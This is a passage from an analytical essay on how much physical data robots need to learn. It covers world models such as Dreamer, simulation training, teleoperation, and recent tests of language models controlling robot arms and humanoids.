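GEN-1.5 sometimes departs further from its examples. After fine-tuning on 5 minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it was given a dustpan instead, and used it to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. Generalist AI searched about 1.9 million scenes from the pretraining data and found no close match. The company doesn't give a success rate for the dustpan, and the search compared text descriptions, so it could have missed a similar movement that was described differently. Even so, the robot changed its strategy to suit a tool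 that nobody had demonstrated, which is hard to explain as just picking a known skill from a list.

Together, these tests suggest that a demonstration mainly specifies which task to do, though it also somewhat extends what the robot can do. The new movements seem to be ones that a camera can see and the network's existing control can carry out. There is no good evidence yet that one demonstration can teach a robot an unfamiliar way of responding to touch.

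### With little physical pretraining

S1 improved with more pretraining, which is the most relevant result for an AI with little physical data, such as one just out of a software intelligence explosion. After 1,000 hours of pretraining, the video-prompted policy completed only 43% of steps, even on tasks it had trained on. It reached its high score on unseen tasks after pretraining on a hundred times more data. GEN-1.5's ability appeared only after months of pretraining on a very large collection of physical recordings. So, as with fine-tuned models, most of the physical data has to come earlier, in pretraining.

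The variety of demonstrations seems to matter more than the hours recorded. Patel and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of demonstrations, training on more drawings with fewer examples of each worked better. The system could copy unseen drawings only after sufficiently varied training, and its errors kept falling until the training set included roughly 1,000 different drawings. For rearranging objects on a table, a few hundred tasks were enough. Their physical drawing robot learned from about 5,800 recordings in total, a tiny number by industrial standards.

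*In-Context Imitation Learning* (2024) introduced an earlier system that used 1,098 recordings of 29 tasks made up of six basic movements. Huang and colleagues report that a version trained only on DROID, a general robot dataset, made no progress on the same tests. They link the difference to whether the same scene allows several tasks. If the robot in the training data always opens a closed drawer, a network can ignore the demonstration and still predict the right actions. It learns to use demonstrations only if it can't predict the right actions without them. A company could deliberately record several tasks in the same scene, which might reduce the number of hours of data it has to collect.

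Engineers can also build in some of the knowledge a robot needs. Dreczkowski and colleagues taught a robot 1,000 tasks with one demonstration each. This took a person 17 hours, or about a minute per task. Their method looks up the stored demonstration whose description and object shape best match the present task, moves the gripper to the same position relative to the object, and replays the recorded movement, all without training a large policy on physical data. The robot succeeded in 78% of attempts at these tasks and 68% of attempts at tasks with objects it had not seen. In a smaller comparison, the method did better with three demonstrations per task than ordinary behavioural cloning did with 50.

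Most of the prior was the assumption that a movement which works on one mug will work on the next, once the gripper is in the right place. This assumption works very well for wiping, stacking and picking things up, where success rates passed 80%. It fails where contact matters more. The robot had trouble putting plugs into sockets because it couldn't correct an error of a few millimetres once the replay had begun. It also had trouble with soft objects such as backpacks, because it couldn't see how stiff they were. So a learner that understands geometry well but has little physical experience could do many everyday tasks after one demonstration, but would probably struggle with much of a plumber's work. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect behavioural cloning to overtake their method with enough data.

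S1 still does worse than a person, and as with GEN-1, a shortage of hours can't explain why. The 100,000 hours of pretraining in Skild AI's experiment are about as many as an 18-year-old has spent awake. An 18-year-old who had just watched someone pot a plant would rarely fail at a third of the steps.

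## Replacing physical trials with computation

Pretraining and demonstrations reduce the data a robot needs to collect by supplying knowledge from elsewhere. A robot can also learn more from its own experience by using more computation. If it drops a mug, it can predict what would have happened with a tighter grip or a slower lift, and practise those alternatives without another physical trial. This requires a world model, a learned predictor of an action's effects.

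### Practising inside a prediction

Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, tried this on four robots with a program called Dreamer, which repeats a loop:

1. The robot acts using its current policy, which is useless at first. Dreamer stores what the robot sensed, what it did and how much reward it got.
2. Dreamer trains a network on these records to predict the next state and reward from the present state and an action. The network compresses the sensor readings into a short code and predicts the next code instead of the next image, which takes less computing and reduces the build-up of errors.
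3. Dreamer runs the policy inside the predictor for 16 steps at a time. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward would follow after that.
4. Dreamer adjusts the policy towards the actions that led to more predicted reward.
5. The robot tries the new policy. Where the predictions were wrong, the new records correct them.

Only the first and last steps need the robot. The others run on a computer while the robot keeps moving. A single policy update can use 16,000 or more simulated steps, which is over 13 minutes of movement at 20 commands a second.

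The simulated attempts last only sixteen steps, less than a second of walking, because errors grow as each prediction becomes the input to the next.

### From walking to Minecraft

One of the four robots was a four-legged Unitree A1, which started on its back. It rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after an hour. In the same time, a standard method without a world model learned only to roll over. Wu and colleagues then pushed the robot with a pole, and within 10 minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones.

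Two robot arms learned from camera images to move objects between bins, one in 8 hours and the other in 10. They became nearly as fast as a person operating the arm. But when sunrise cast sharp shadows across one arm's bins, its performance collapsed and took about five hours to recover, whereas a person wouldn't have to relearn the task because of a shadow.

Two months later, *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) reported that the same model of robot had learned to walk in 20 minutes without a world model. It learned on grass, mulch and a hiking trail as well as indoors. The program reused its stored records to update its critic up to 20 times for each new sample, instead of the usual once. This normally makes a critic's estimates far too high, but simple techniques that restrain the network prevented it. This method also uses more computation to reduce the need for data,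 but it does so by reusing real experience instead of simulating more.

The difference between Smith's twenty minutes and Wu's hour is less impressive than it sounds, because some of it came from what the engineers already knew about walking. A separate learned policy put Smith's robot back on its feet after each fall. The program also let the joints move only within a limited range around a standing pose, a limit that Smith and colleagues found crucial.

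In *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the program also uses its predictor to plan each move. It picks several possible actions, simulates what would follow, drops the less promising half and uses its remaining simulations on the rest. It also re-evaluates old records as its predictor improves. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human scores 1, its median was 1.29 and its mean 2.43.

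A few games pull the mean up. In Breakout, the program scored almost 14 on this scale. In Private Eye, a detective game in which rewards are rare, it got about 100 points and the human about 70,000. A person can guess that a detective should look for clues, but the program has to find a reward by chance before it has anything useful to practise. More computing power doesn't help much if the records don't contain the event that matters.

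Later work removed live practice. An earlier version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft within 100 million steps of live play, or about 1,400 hours at 20 steps a second. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) introduced its successor, Dreamer 4, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Its only game data was 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, and all its practice took place inside its world model.

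In 1,000 one-hour test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Still, doing so takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and an older OpenAI program trained on 270,000 hours of video rarely got further than making sticks.

Hafner and colleagues also tested how much of the recorded play needed to be labelled with the player's key presses and mouse movements. With labels for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the world model got 85% of the benefit of labelling every hour on one measure of image accuracy, and the full benefit on another. The model learned most of what it knew about how the game behaves from unlabelled video, and needed relatively few labelled hours to connect that knowledge to the controls.

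If robots can learn the way agents do in Minecraft, the millions of hours of head-camera video that firms now hold could supply most of a world model, and a much smaller amount of robot data could supply the rest. But this may work less well for robots, because a camera doesn't record the torque on a stuck bolt, whereas Minecraft shows a player nearly everything that matters. Each bolt is also stuck slightly differently, while each kind of Minecraft block always breaks in the same way.

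### Handling real objects

By 2026, several groups had tried world models on real manipulation tasks. In *WorldSample*, Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm 20 demonstrations of each of five tasks, such as inserting a part or assembling pieces, and then let it practise. After each real attempt, their program slightly altered the robot's actions, predicted the video that would have resulted and judged whether the altered attempt would have succeeded. It then trained the policy on both real and predicted attempts.

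| Source of practice | Average success | Average training time |
|---|---|---|
| Real attempts only | 56% | 83 minutes |
| Heavier use of predicted attempts (a method called WMPO) | 69% | 547 minutes |
| WorldSample's mixture | 82% | 64 minutes |

The mixture cut robot time by 23% and produced a much better policy, so the time saved at equal skill is probably larger. For insertion, the success rate rose from 63% to 95% in half the time. For assembly, it rose from 10% to 42%, which is still far too unreliable for practical use.

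In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used 100 demonstrations and 120 real attempts per task, then trained the policy inside a world model. Average success on six real tasks rose from 39.2% to 55.8%. Success on the four-stage task of packing a phone rose from 30% to 75%.

Zhou and colleagues explain how practice inside a learned world model can make a robot worse. Suppose the recordings nearly always show a bottle staying in the gripper. The world model may then predict that the bottle will stay there even if the grip is too loose. The policy is rewarded for the loose grip and learns to use it, so more simulated practice makes the real robot worse. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by starting short simulated attempts from recorded moments, where the predictions are most accurate. The framework they build on also collects a few new real attempts after the policy has changed,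 to correct the world model.

A world model can also produce a lot of unusable practice. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), a program generated 3,000 simulated attempts at emptying a bin in each round and kept those that made progress and matched the robot's commands. Only 553 passed in the first round and 365 in the second. According to *RISE* (2026), part of the problem is that most approaches favour video that looks plausible over video that responds correctly to commands.

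### Simulators built from physics

Engineers can also write a simulator by hand, using the laws of motion. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* expresses the difference between such a simulator and reality with two equations:

x(t+1) = f_sim(x(t), u(t), e)

x(t+1) = f_real(x(t), u(t)).

Here x is the state, u is the command, and e stands for the simulator's settings, such as masses. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the simulated and real results. A policy that depends on some detail of f_sim may fail on the real robot.

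The usual remedy is to vary e at random during training. *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* (2026) gives the example of a humanoid whose left ankle bushing has worn down by 0.2 millimetres after 1,200 hours. Nobody has to measure the wear if the policy was trained on a wide enough range of ankle looseness.

Engineers often add a second training stage, as described in slides from Stanford (2026). They first train a "teacher" policy with information only a simulator can provide, such as the exact terrain and the forces on each foot. Then they train a "student" policy to match the teacher using only recent readings from the joints and motion sensors. The student has to infer whether the ground is slippery from the robot's recent movement, which a real robot can also do.

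Training in simulation has worked very well for walking. Smith and colleagues cite a controller that trained on 1.2 billion simulated samples, equal to about four and a half months of walking, and could then cross many kinds of real terrain. A simulator can produce that much experience in a day. Lee (2026) reports in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the robotics company Figure used the same approach for its humanoid, which walked without any changes to the trained policy. Lee adds that the approach works less well for many other tasks.

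Walking is easier to simulate for several reasons. A walking robot mostly touches one thing, the ground, and only with its feet. Its designers know the size and mass of its legs. It can walk using its joint and motion sensors alone, so the simulator doesn't have to produce realistic images. If a step lands slightly wrong, the next one can correct it.

A robot working with its hands touches objects that somebody else made, usually has to see them, and may get only one try. *Fifty Failures a Day* reports that skills learned in simulation tend to fail at the point of contact.

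Soft objects are harder still, because they take far more numbers to describe. The position and motion of a rigid block take 12 numbers, and its mass and how that mass is distributed take another 10. A cloth modelled as a grid of 100 by 100 points takes 60,000 numbers for position and motion alone, and its stretchiness can vary from place to place. The force between sticky surfaces also depends on what happened earlier, such as how long they have been pressed together and how much dirt they have picked up.

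Researchers who use a world model don't have to write equations for all this. One of Wu's robot arms learned to move a soft object that would have been hard to simulate accurately, but it had to handle the real object for hours.

### From a real scene to a simulator and back

The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects conventional simulators to win anyway. He argues by analogy with language models, which were unreliable when trained only to imitate text and improved greatly once companies also trained them by scoring the results of their own attempts. Robots trained by imitation have the same weakness, and correcting their mistakes by hand for every new task would take far too much work. Vedder therefore proposes measuring a real scene, rebuilding it in a physics simulator, training the policy there by trial and error, and putting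 the trained policy back on the robot.

In *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), the company World Labs describes a system that captures a robot, its cameras, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations, and turns them into a simulation. The system then varies the clutter, lighting, physics and starting positions to create thousands of versions. World Labs reports that policies trained this way, with no real-world training data, ran for hours on physical robots. In one box-packing test, the same sequence of commands produced closely matching movements in the simulator and in reality.

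The claim of "no real-world training data" applies only to the policy. The company still needed physical data, including demonstrations of the task, to build the simulator. This may be a much better use of the data, since one captured scene can produce thousands of variations.

Building simulators is largely software work, so it should get cheaper as AI improves. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses research by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and colleagues in which coding agents set up the simulations and write the rules for scoring success, without any demonstrations. O'Shei objects that a policy trained this way learns to suit the simulator's assumptions instead of the friction, loose gears and noisy sensors of a real machine.

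### Whether simulated practice counts

Byrnes argues that simulated practice should count when comparing how machines and people learn. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, trained on about 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. A person who replays a chess game mentally notices little else, so imagined practice takes the place of other experience, but a computer can add months of simulated practice to every hour of real practice.

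The reply is that a shortage of physical data limits only physical trials. If a robot needs one hour of real walking and a year of simulated walking, the simulated year takes some computing time but doesn't wear out the motors. Byrnes accepts that these methods are useful when there is plenty of computing power and little data.

Both points are right, because they concern different questions. Dreamer's success in learning to walk in an hour is weak evidence that its learning method is as good as a brain's, but much better evidence that a robot could need little physical data even without a brain-like method. This supports the efficient-learner side only where the simulated practice is accurate. In those cases, the gap between people and machines might matter less for automation than Byrnes's comparison suggests.

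### Does an accurate simulator need the data it replaces?

Those who think smarter learners will still need a lot of physical data can argue that simulation is circular. A robot can learn to turn a seized valve in a simulator only if the simulator models seized valves accurately, and somebody has to turn real ones to build such a simulator.

Xue and colleagues' results support this for learned world models. Their general-purpose video predictor did badly on the robot's tasks, and training it on demonstrations helped only a little, because the lack of mistakes in demonstrations limits a predictor just as it limits a policy. Adding the robot's own attempts, including failures, cut the squared error in the predictor's images by a factor of almost 90.

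More computing power can't fix such errors. Suppose a world model overestimates the reward by ε at every step, and the program counts each later step γ times as much as the one before. The total overestimate is

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.997, the value used for Dreamer 4, the total error is 333 times the error at each step. Further practice makes the policy better at earning the predicted reward, including the part that the real environment would not provide.

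Known physics avoids this circularity for a large class of problems. A robot doesn't need physical trials to discover how gravity works, for example. If the equations are right and only a few values are unknown, the robot can measure them in a few touches, or practise in simulation across their plausible range and adjust during the real task. *Robotic World Model* (2025) cites a project in which a robot learned to walk from three minutes of real-world data, using a model that combined known physics with learned parts. Wu's robot needed an hour and Smith's needed 20 minutes, although the experiments differed in other ways.

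Known physics helps less with the valve, because nobody can see how the rust has formed inside it. Varying the friction in the simulator prepares a robot for stiffer and looser valves. To prepare it for a valve that sticks, suddenly gives way and then sticks again, someone has to have noticed that behaviour in a real valve and added an equation for it to the simulator.

Engineers have long measured friction, stiffness and wear, and an AI that has read their handbooks could write much of this into a simulator without any physical trials of its own. It would still need real trials with a robot to find out what the simulator left out, but these could be few, because the robot would only have to investigate cases where the simulator's predictions fail. Once the AI had added the missing behaviour, every other robot could practise in the improved simulator.

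The objection therefore shows that a simulator can't eliminate the need for physical data, but the simulator could still need less data than it saves.

### How much data computation has bought

The best available comparisons give very different rates of exchange:

| Task | Real data with more computation | Real data with less computation | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (Smith and colleagues) | 20,000 samples | 160,000 samples, on a simpler robot | Up to 20 updates per sample instead of the usual one |
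| Walking, trained in a simulator | None for training | 20,000 samples | 1.2 billion simulated samples |
| Five handling tasks (Xue and colleagues) | 64 minutes | 83 minutes | Predicted video of altered attempts |
| Minecraft (Hafner and colleagues) | 2,541 hours | 270,000 hours | World model trained on 256 to 1,024 specialised chips |

None of these isolates the effect of computation, because the methods, robots and final skill levels also differ. Smith's program made up to 400,000 updates, 20 for each of its 20,000 samples. The older experiment would have made 160,000 at the usual rate of one per sample. On those figures, Smith's program used an eighth of the data and made two and a half times as many updates. If the updates were the main cause, that is a large saving in data for a modest increase in updating.

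Training in a simulator uses far more computation. The walking controller in the second row used 60,000 simulated samples for each real one that Smith's robot needed, though it also learned to handle more kinds of ground. A robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's cube got 13,000 years of simulated practice in several months. A thousand real hands running continuously would have needed 13 years to get as much practice.

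The saving in physical trials seems to depend more on the simulator's accuracy than on the amount of computation. Computation replaced all the physical trials for walking, where the physics is well understood, and cut the trials needed about a hundredfold in a video game whose rules never change. For real objects, it saved about a quarter of the robot's time and raised the success rate. A robot learning to fit pipes could probably do most of its practice at reaching, carrying and lining up rigid parts in a simulator, but it would currently have to strip some real threads to learn how a thread feels just before it strips.

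## Whether a mind trained on text and code could operate a robot

Even with a simulator, developers still have to train a policy for each kind of task. Byrnes expects a capable enough AI to skip that step and operate the robot directly, as a person does by remote control. In 2026 researchers began testing something close to this by having general-purpose language models control robot arms.

### The teleoperation argument

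A reader's comment under Inference Magazine's article on robots gives the fullest version of the argument:

1. People get good at operating an unfamiliar teleoperated robot after hours of practice, not years.
2. If an AI can't do at least as well, it isn't yet more capable than people, so there has been no true intelligence explosion.
3. After a true intelligence explosion, then, an AI could do any job through a robot that a person could do through it.

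The comment adds that teleoperated robots seem to be better and cheaper than one would guess from studying autonomous ones. A film from around 2008 gives this some support. It shows Stanford's PR1 robot tidying a living room with simple grippers while a person steers it, long before a robot could do that by itself.

Byrnes makes the same case in *Foom & Doom 1* and relies on it heavily elsewhere. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* describes a hypothetical AI on an otherwise empty Earth with one server, a solar cell and a single teleoperated robot body. Byrnes thinks this robot could plausibly build a second one from salvaged parts, and so on.

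The second step is partly a matter of definition. A software intelligence explosion requires AI that is better than people at AI research, but such an AI might still be very bad at operating a robot. Refusing to call that a true intelligence explosion would not give the AI the skills for physical work. The important question is whether AI becomes good at operating robots at the same time as it becomes good at research, or well after.

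An experiment with a robot dog suggests that a model can be quick at programming a robot but still unable to handle objects well with it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how eight Anthropic researchers, none of them a robotics expert, split into two teams and tried to program the dog to fetch a beach ball. One team could use the company's language model, Claude. Ilie, Freeman and Troy's follow-up, *Project Fetch* (2026), gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. It finished four of them in under 10 minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the faster team and 361 for the slower one. But it couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back, which the researchers had managed with a handheld controller after some practice.

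The same model was almost 20 times as fast as people at engineering but worse than beginners at steering. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the beginners also failed when they had to write a program to fetch the ball instead of steering by hand.

### How quickly people learn to operate a robot

Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* also relies on the first premise but cites no study. Fu, Zhao and Finn (2024) measured something close to this in *Mobile ALOHA*. Eight graduate students, half of whom had never teleoperated anything, spent three minutes getting used to a two-armed robot on wheels, then watched an expert do two tasks and tried each five times. Their average time fell from 46 to 28 seconds for wiping up spilled wine and from 75 to 36 seconds for using a cabinet. By the fifth attempt, after about ten minutes at the controls, they were close to the expert's speed.

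The design of the robot explains some of this. The operator holds a pair of arms with the same joints as the robot's, and the robot copies their movements, so the students hardly had to learn what their commands did.

Robotic surgery is a harder test. Ahlering and colleagues (2003) followed a surgeon with long experience of open prostate operations but none of keyhole surgery. With the da Vinci robot, the surgeon needed 8 to 12 operations to match the results that skilled keyhole surgeons had reported after more than 100 operations without a robot. Thompson and colleagues (2014, *European Urology*) applied a stricter standard to another surgeon, who had already done about 3,000 open operations. This surgeon needed around 100 robotic operations to remove tumours as cleanly as in open surgery, and 182 before patients' early bladder control was as good. If each operation takes three hours, 100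 take 300 hours.

The first premise therefore holds for household tasks but is much too optimistic for the most demanding work. A plumber's work is probably in between.

All these people also brought a lifetime of handling things. The students had wiped up spills before, and both surgeons already knew the operation. Their few minutes or hours of new data added to that experience, as the teenager's 20 hours of driving did, so the first premise can't show that an AI without a bodily past would learn as quickly. Finding out requires testing such an AI at the controls of a robot.

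### Language models at the controls

Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, did this with nine language models and one real two-armed robot. Each attempt ran as follows:

1. The model received the task, a description of how to operate the robot, and images from three cameras.
2. For each arm it wrote seven numbers, which gave the gripper's position, its orientation and how far it should open.
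3. Ordinary software worked out the joint angles for that position and moved the arm.
4. The model received new images and wrote the next command, until it declared the task finished or had used 40 commands.

This loop doesn't change the model's weights or require a demonstration. These models were trained mainly on text, code and images, so their physical data must be tiny next to the hundreds of thousands of hours used to train GEN-1. However, outsiders can't check how much robot data each model was trained on, and the web contains plenty of robot code and video.

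The earliest results were poor. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tested only the high-level decisions of language models controlling a household robot, which chose from ready-made commands such as going forward or rotating. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* reports on a later test in which models wrote control code for seven tasks with robot arms. They failed without human-designed components, although letting them debug and retry their code made up much of the difference.

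In July 2026, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al.) reported that models directing a simulated arm completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a robotics benchmark, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5, according to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026). *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Leet et al., 2026) describes the evaluation behind this result, in which Astra beat all 40 published entries across 42 simulated tasks. Leet and colleagues stopped testing Astra on real arms after 33 attempts because its commands kept damaging the hardware.

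Several tests put weaker and stronger models through the same tasks. *VIA* (2026) introduces a software interface through which unmodified language models control robots. Its results and those of the other two groups point the same way:

| Measure | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score across many robot bodies (Berman and colleagues) | 0.115 (Claude Opus 4) | 0.389 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
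| Success on one set of tasks (*VIA*) | 38% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Grasps that closed on nothing (Leet and colleagues) | 64% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 46% (GPT-6.1 Sol) |

The middle row combines two kinds of improvement, since Terra is both older and from a lower tier. A third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is from the same generation as Terra and scored 73%.

On the real robot, the best average score was 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The score counts partial progress, and the models seldom finished a task within 40 commands. Leet and colleagues estimate that the record score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026, with a 95% range of 36 to 60 days. That pace can't continue, because one more doubling would take the score to 97%. Leet and colleagues also report no scores for people operating the same arms under the same limit, a comparison needed for the teleoperation argument.

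Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) comes closest to testing the first premise, an unfamiliar body and a little practice. Each model got five practice attempts per task with a simulated humanoid that has 29 joints and three-fingered hands, then faced ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

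A person with five attempts at steering that humanoid would probably get some laundry into the machine, so the models don't yet pass the test in the second premise. Still, a year earlier the best models struggled to steer a household robot around an office. They have reached this level with very little physical data, which is the strongest evidence yet that general ability can replace some of that data.

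### Where the attempts fail

The improvement could come from better planning, such as deciding to open the cupboard before picking up the plate, or from more accurate movement. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined this one action at a time across 12 benchmarks. Astra wrote down its intention before each movement, and a second copy judged from the images whether the movement had achieved it. Most failures came from poor grasps, though in tasks with tight tolerances most came from parts that didn't line up. Acting on the wrong object, or in the wrong order, accounted for only 0.2% of failures.

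That last figure may overstate how well Astra plans. Du and colleagues counted a choice as wrong only when the movement contradicted the stated intention, so a foolish intention carried out well would count as a success.

Other evidence suggests that planning is no longer the main problem. In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) changed one feature of the setup at a time on 20 simulated tasks, with three attempts at each. Asking for an explicit plan first made no real difference (62% success, compared with 65% without it). Removing the robot's wrist camera cut success from 65% to 30%, and sharper images raised it from 65% to 83%.

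They then asked the model to estimate where objects were, without moving anything. Its errors were about as large as the gripper's misses in failed grasps. The arm went where the model sent it, but the model had misjudged the position. Berman and colleagues also found that models had trouble judging where objects were. When they gave Claude Mythos Preview a cursor that reports which object lies at a chosen point in the image and how far away it is, its success rate on a set of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

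Much of these models' apparent clumsiness therefore comes from poor measurement from images. This favors the efficient-learner side, because better cameras and better training on images could fix the problem without any recordings of physical contact.

The stronger models also check their work better. One of the tasks on Leet's robot was to stack bowls that were too wide for the gripper, so the robot had to pinch the thin rim. The gripper gave almost the same reading when it held a rim as when it had closed on nothing. The stronger models lifted the bowl a little to check whether they were holding it, while the weaker ones often relied on the reading and let go of bowls they were already holding. All five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, and none of the four weaker models did so in more than 25%. One would expect a learner that chooses informative trials to need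 less physical data in this way.

Du and colleagues also found that Astra later corrected 58% of its failed actions, and that half of its successful attempts included at least one failure. Unlike a policy trained only on flawless demonstrations, Astra could work out a correction from what it saw, at least when the mistake was visible and the object was still within reach.

It recovered less often from poor alignment than from a missed grasp. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese article on early experiments with Astra, describes a similar weakness. Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The block can be a few centimetres off and still land in the bowl. The slot leaves almost no room for error, and the last few millimetres depend on how the piece catches on the edge. Joining two pipes is much more like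 fitting the puzzle piece than putting a block in a bowl.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests as well as an adult, but far harder to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that evolution has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find walking easy because they inherit much of the solution, which an engineer has to work out from nothing.

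If this is right, an AI that has just surpassed people at research should still be clumsy. Today's models fit that description rather well. *LLM robots can't pass butter*, by Andon Labs, the company behind Butter-Bench, reports that its robot could solve maths problems that nobody at the company could, but kept driving off the stairs when asked to clean the office. The humanoid that did sums on an abacus without a mistake couldn't load a washing machine.

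The paradox also suggests that progress in reasoning should do little for movement, but this has held up less well. GPT-6.1 Sol missed grasps less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Ilie and colleagues say that the gains they saw in Claude came from general improvement, without a concerted effort on robotics. Williams links Astra's skill with robots to a jump in spatial reasoning, which also shows in the computer models it makes of objects such as a car's transmission. Judging where things are in space is one of the old abilities Moravec had in mind, and Astra seems to have gained much of it without handling physical objects.

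Engineers have also solved some of the problems that evolution had to solve. When a model gives a position for the gripper, ordinary software calculates the joint angles and holds the arm steady. When Wu, Liao and colleagues asked for joint angles instead, the model usually wrote code to calculate them and produced them directly only about 30% of the time. Such software can help less with legged robots. None of the models that Berman and colleagues tested could make a humanoid stand up from the floor, even when they were allowed to write a program or train a policy to do it.

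Moravec's paradox is a fair guide to which abilities will come last, but it doesn't predict how many hours of physical data they will take. People who think robot learning is limited by physical data need evidence about those hours to make their case.

### Too slow to steer

Speed is a separate obstacle. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while the models produced one every few seconds. They paused the simulator while the models worked, because otherwise every robot would have fallen over immediately. Huxiu reports that Astra lasted five seconds when controlling a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second.

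An arm bolted to a table can stay still between steps, but the delays take time and money. On Leet's robot, the fastest version of Astra completed one step of a task every 1.1 minutes, at $4.51 a step, or about $245 an hour. The cheapest model cost about $5 an hour but took four minutes a step. Gemini 4 Argon sometimes took so long that an arm overheated while holding itself up.

More physical data wouldn't directly reduce the delay, which comes from the size of the model and the internet connection. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) expects that these limits can be overcome. Isola adds that any robot with an internet connection could then gain new abilities without new hardware, though for now dedicated systems perform far better.

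*Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) proposes a way around the delay. The language model does the task slowly and records itself, and engineers use the recordings to train a small, fast policy that runs near the robot. If a task needs 100 demonstrations and each takes ten minutes, the robot can record them in about 17 hours without a human operator. This method still needs physical data, but the AI would collect it itself, in amounts closer to hours than to years. It only works for tasks that the model can already do slowly, which rules out anything that has to happen fast, such as catching a falling glass.

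### Touch and the limits of the body

Brooks thinks that companies training robots on video of people's hands overlook touch. Speech and image recognition could advance quickly because engineers already had good ways to record sound and pictures. He argues that engineers have no such tradition of recording touch, so the data that matter most don't exist.

In support, Brooks points to films from neurophysiologist Roland Johansson's laboratory. A person picks up a match and lights it in about seven seconds. With numbed fingertips, the same person takes about four times as long. Her brain, muscles and experience are the same in both films, so the difference comes from the missing touch signals.

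She does still light the match, though. The two surgeons who learned to use the da Vinci robot also worked without touch, because the machine didn't pass on any feeling from its instruments. They had to judge how hard they were pulling by watching how far the tissue stretched. Very delicate work is evidently possible through a machine that gives its operator no sense of touch. A defender of Brooks could reply that these surgeons had felt tissue in many earlier operations and so knew what the stretching meant. An AI that has never felt anything would have to learn how stretching relates to force some other way.

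The touch objection combines two problems, a lack of sensors and a lack of recordings. If a robot's fingertip has no sensor, nobody can record what happens there, and no learner, however intelligent, can use the information. Once the fingertip has a good sensor, only the shortage of recordings remains, and a more efficient learner would need fewer of them. Robot hands with only tens of touch sensors still have the first problem. But a robot may need far fewer than the 17,000 receptors of a human hand to fit a pipe, since a person can do it in thick work gloves.

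Strength depends more clearly on the body. According to Inference Magazine, the average man's grip is strong enough to lift about 20 kilograms in each hand. The hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 kilograms, and the Shadow hand, one of the most advanced on sale, can carry only 4. Learning cannot make a hand that carries only 4 kilograms lift a 20-kilogram toolbox, although a clever learner might hook the handle over the robot's forearm instead.

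It can be hard to tell which kind of limit caused a failure. One task on Leet's robot was to stand up bottles that lay near the end of the arms' reach, using grippers that could tilt by only about 34 degrees. The models stood up one bottle in 6 of 180 attempts and never stood up two. The robot's body made the task very awkward, but the models could also have tried dragging the bottles closer first.

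A skilled human operator can help show whether a robot's failure comes from its body or from the AI controlling it. If a person can do the job through the robot, the body is good enough, and an AI that fails with the same robot and cameras still has something to learn. If the person fails, the body may still be good enough, because teleoperation is clumsy. An AI connected directly to the motors and sensors might do better than a person using a pair of handles, so a human operator's performance is only a lower bound on what the body can do.

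Jobs beyond even that require better robot bodies. Inference Magazine describes projects funded by the British research agency ARIA to develop artificial skin and muscles, and predicts that AI will speed up such work without removing the need for prototypes. For example, an AI could suggest where to put the sensors in an artificial skin, but simulations are a poor substitute for testing whether the skin survives a month of hard use.

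## Whether an efficient learner could be developed inside a data centre

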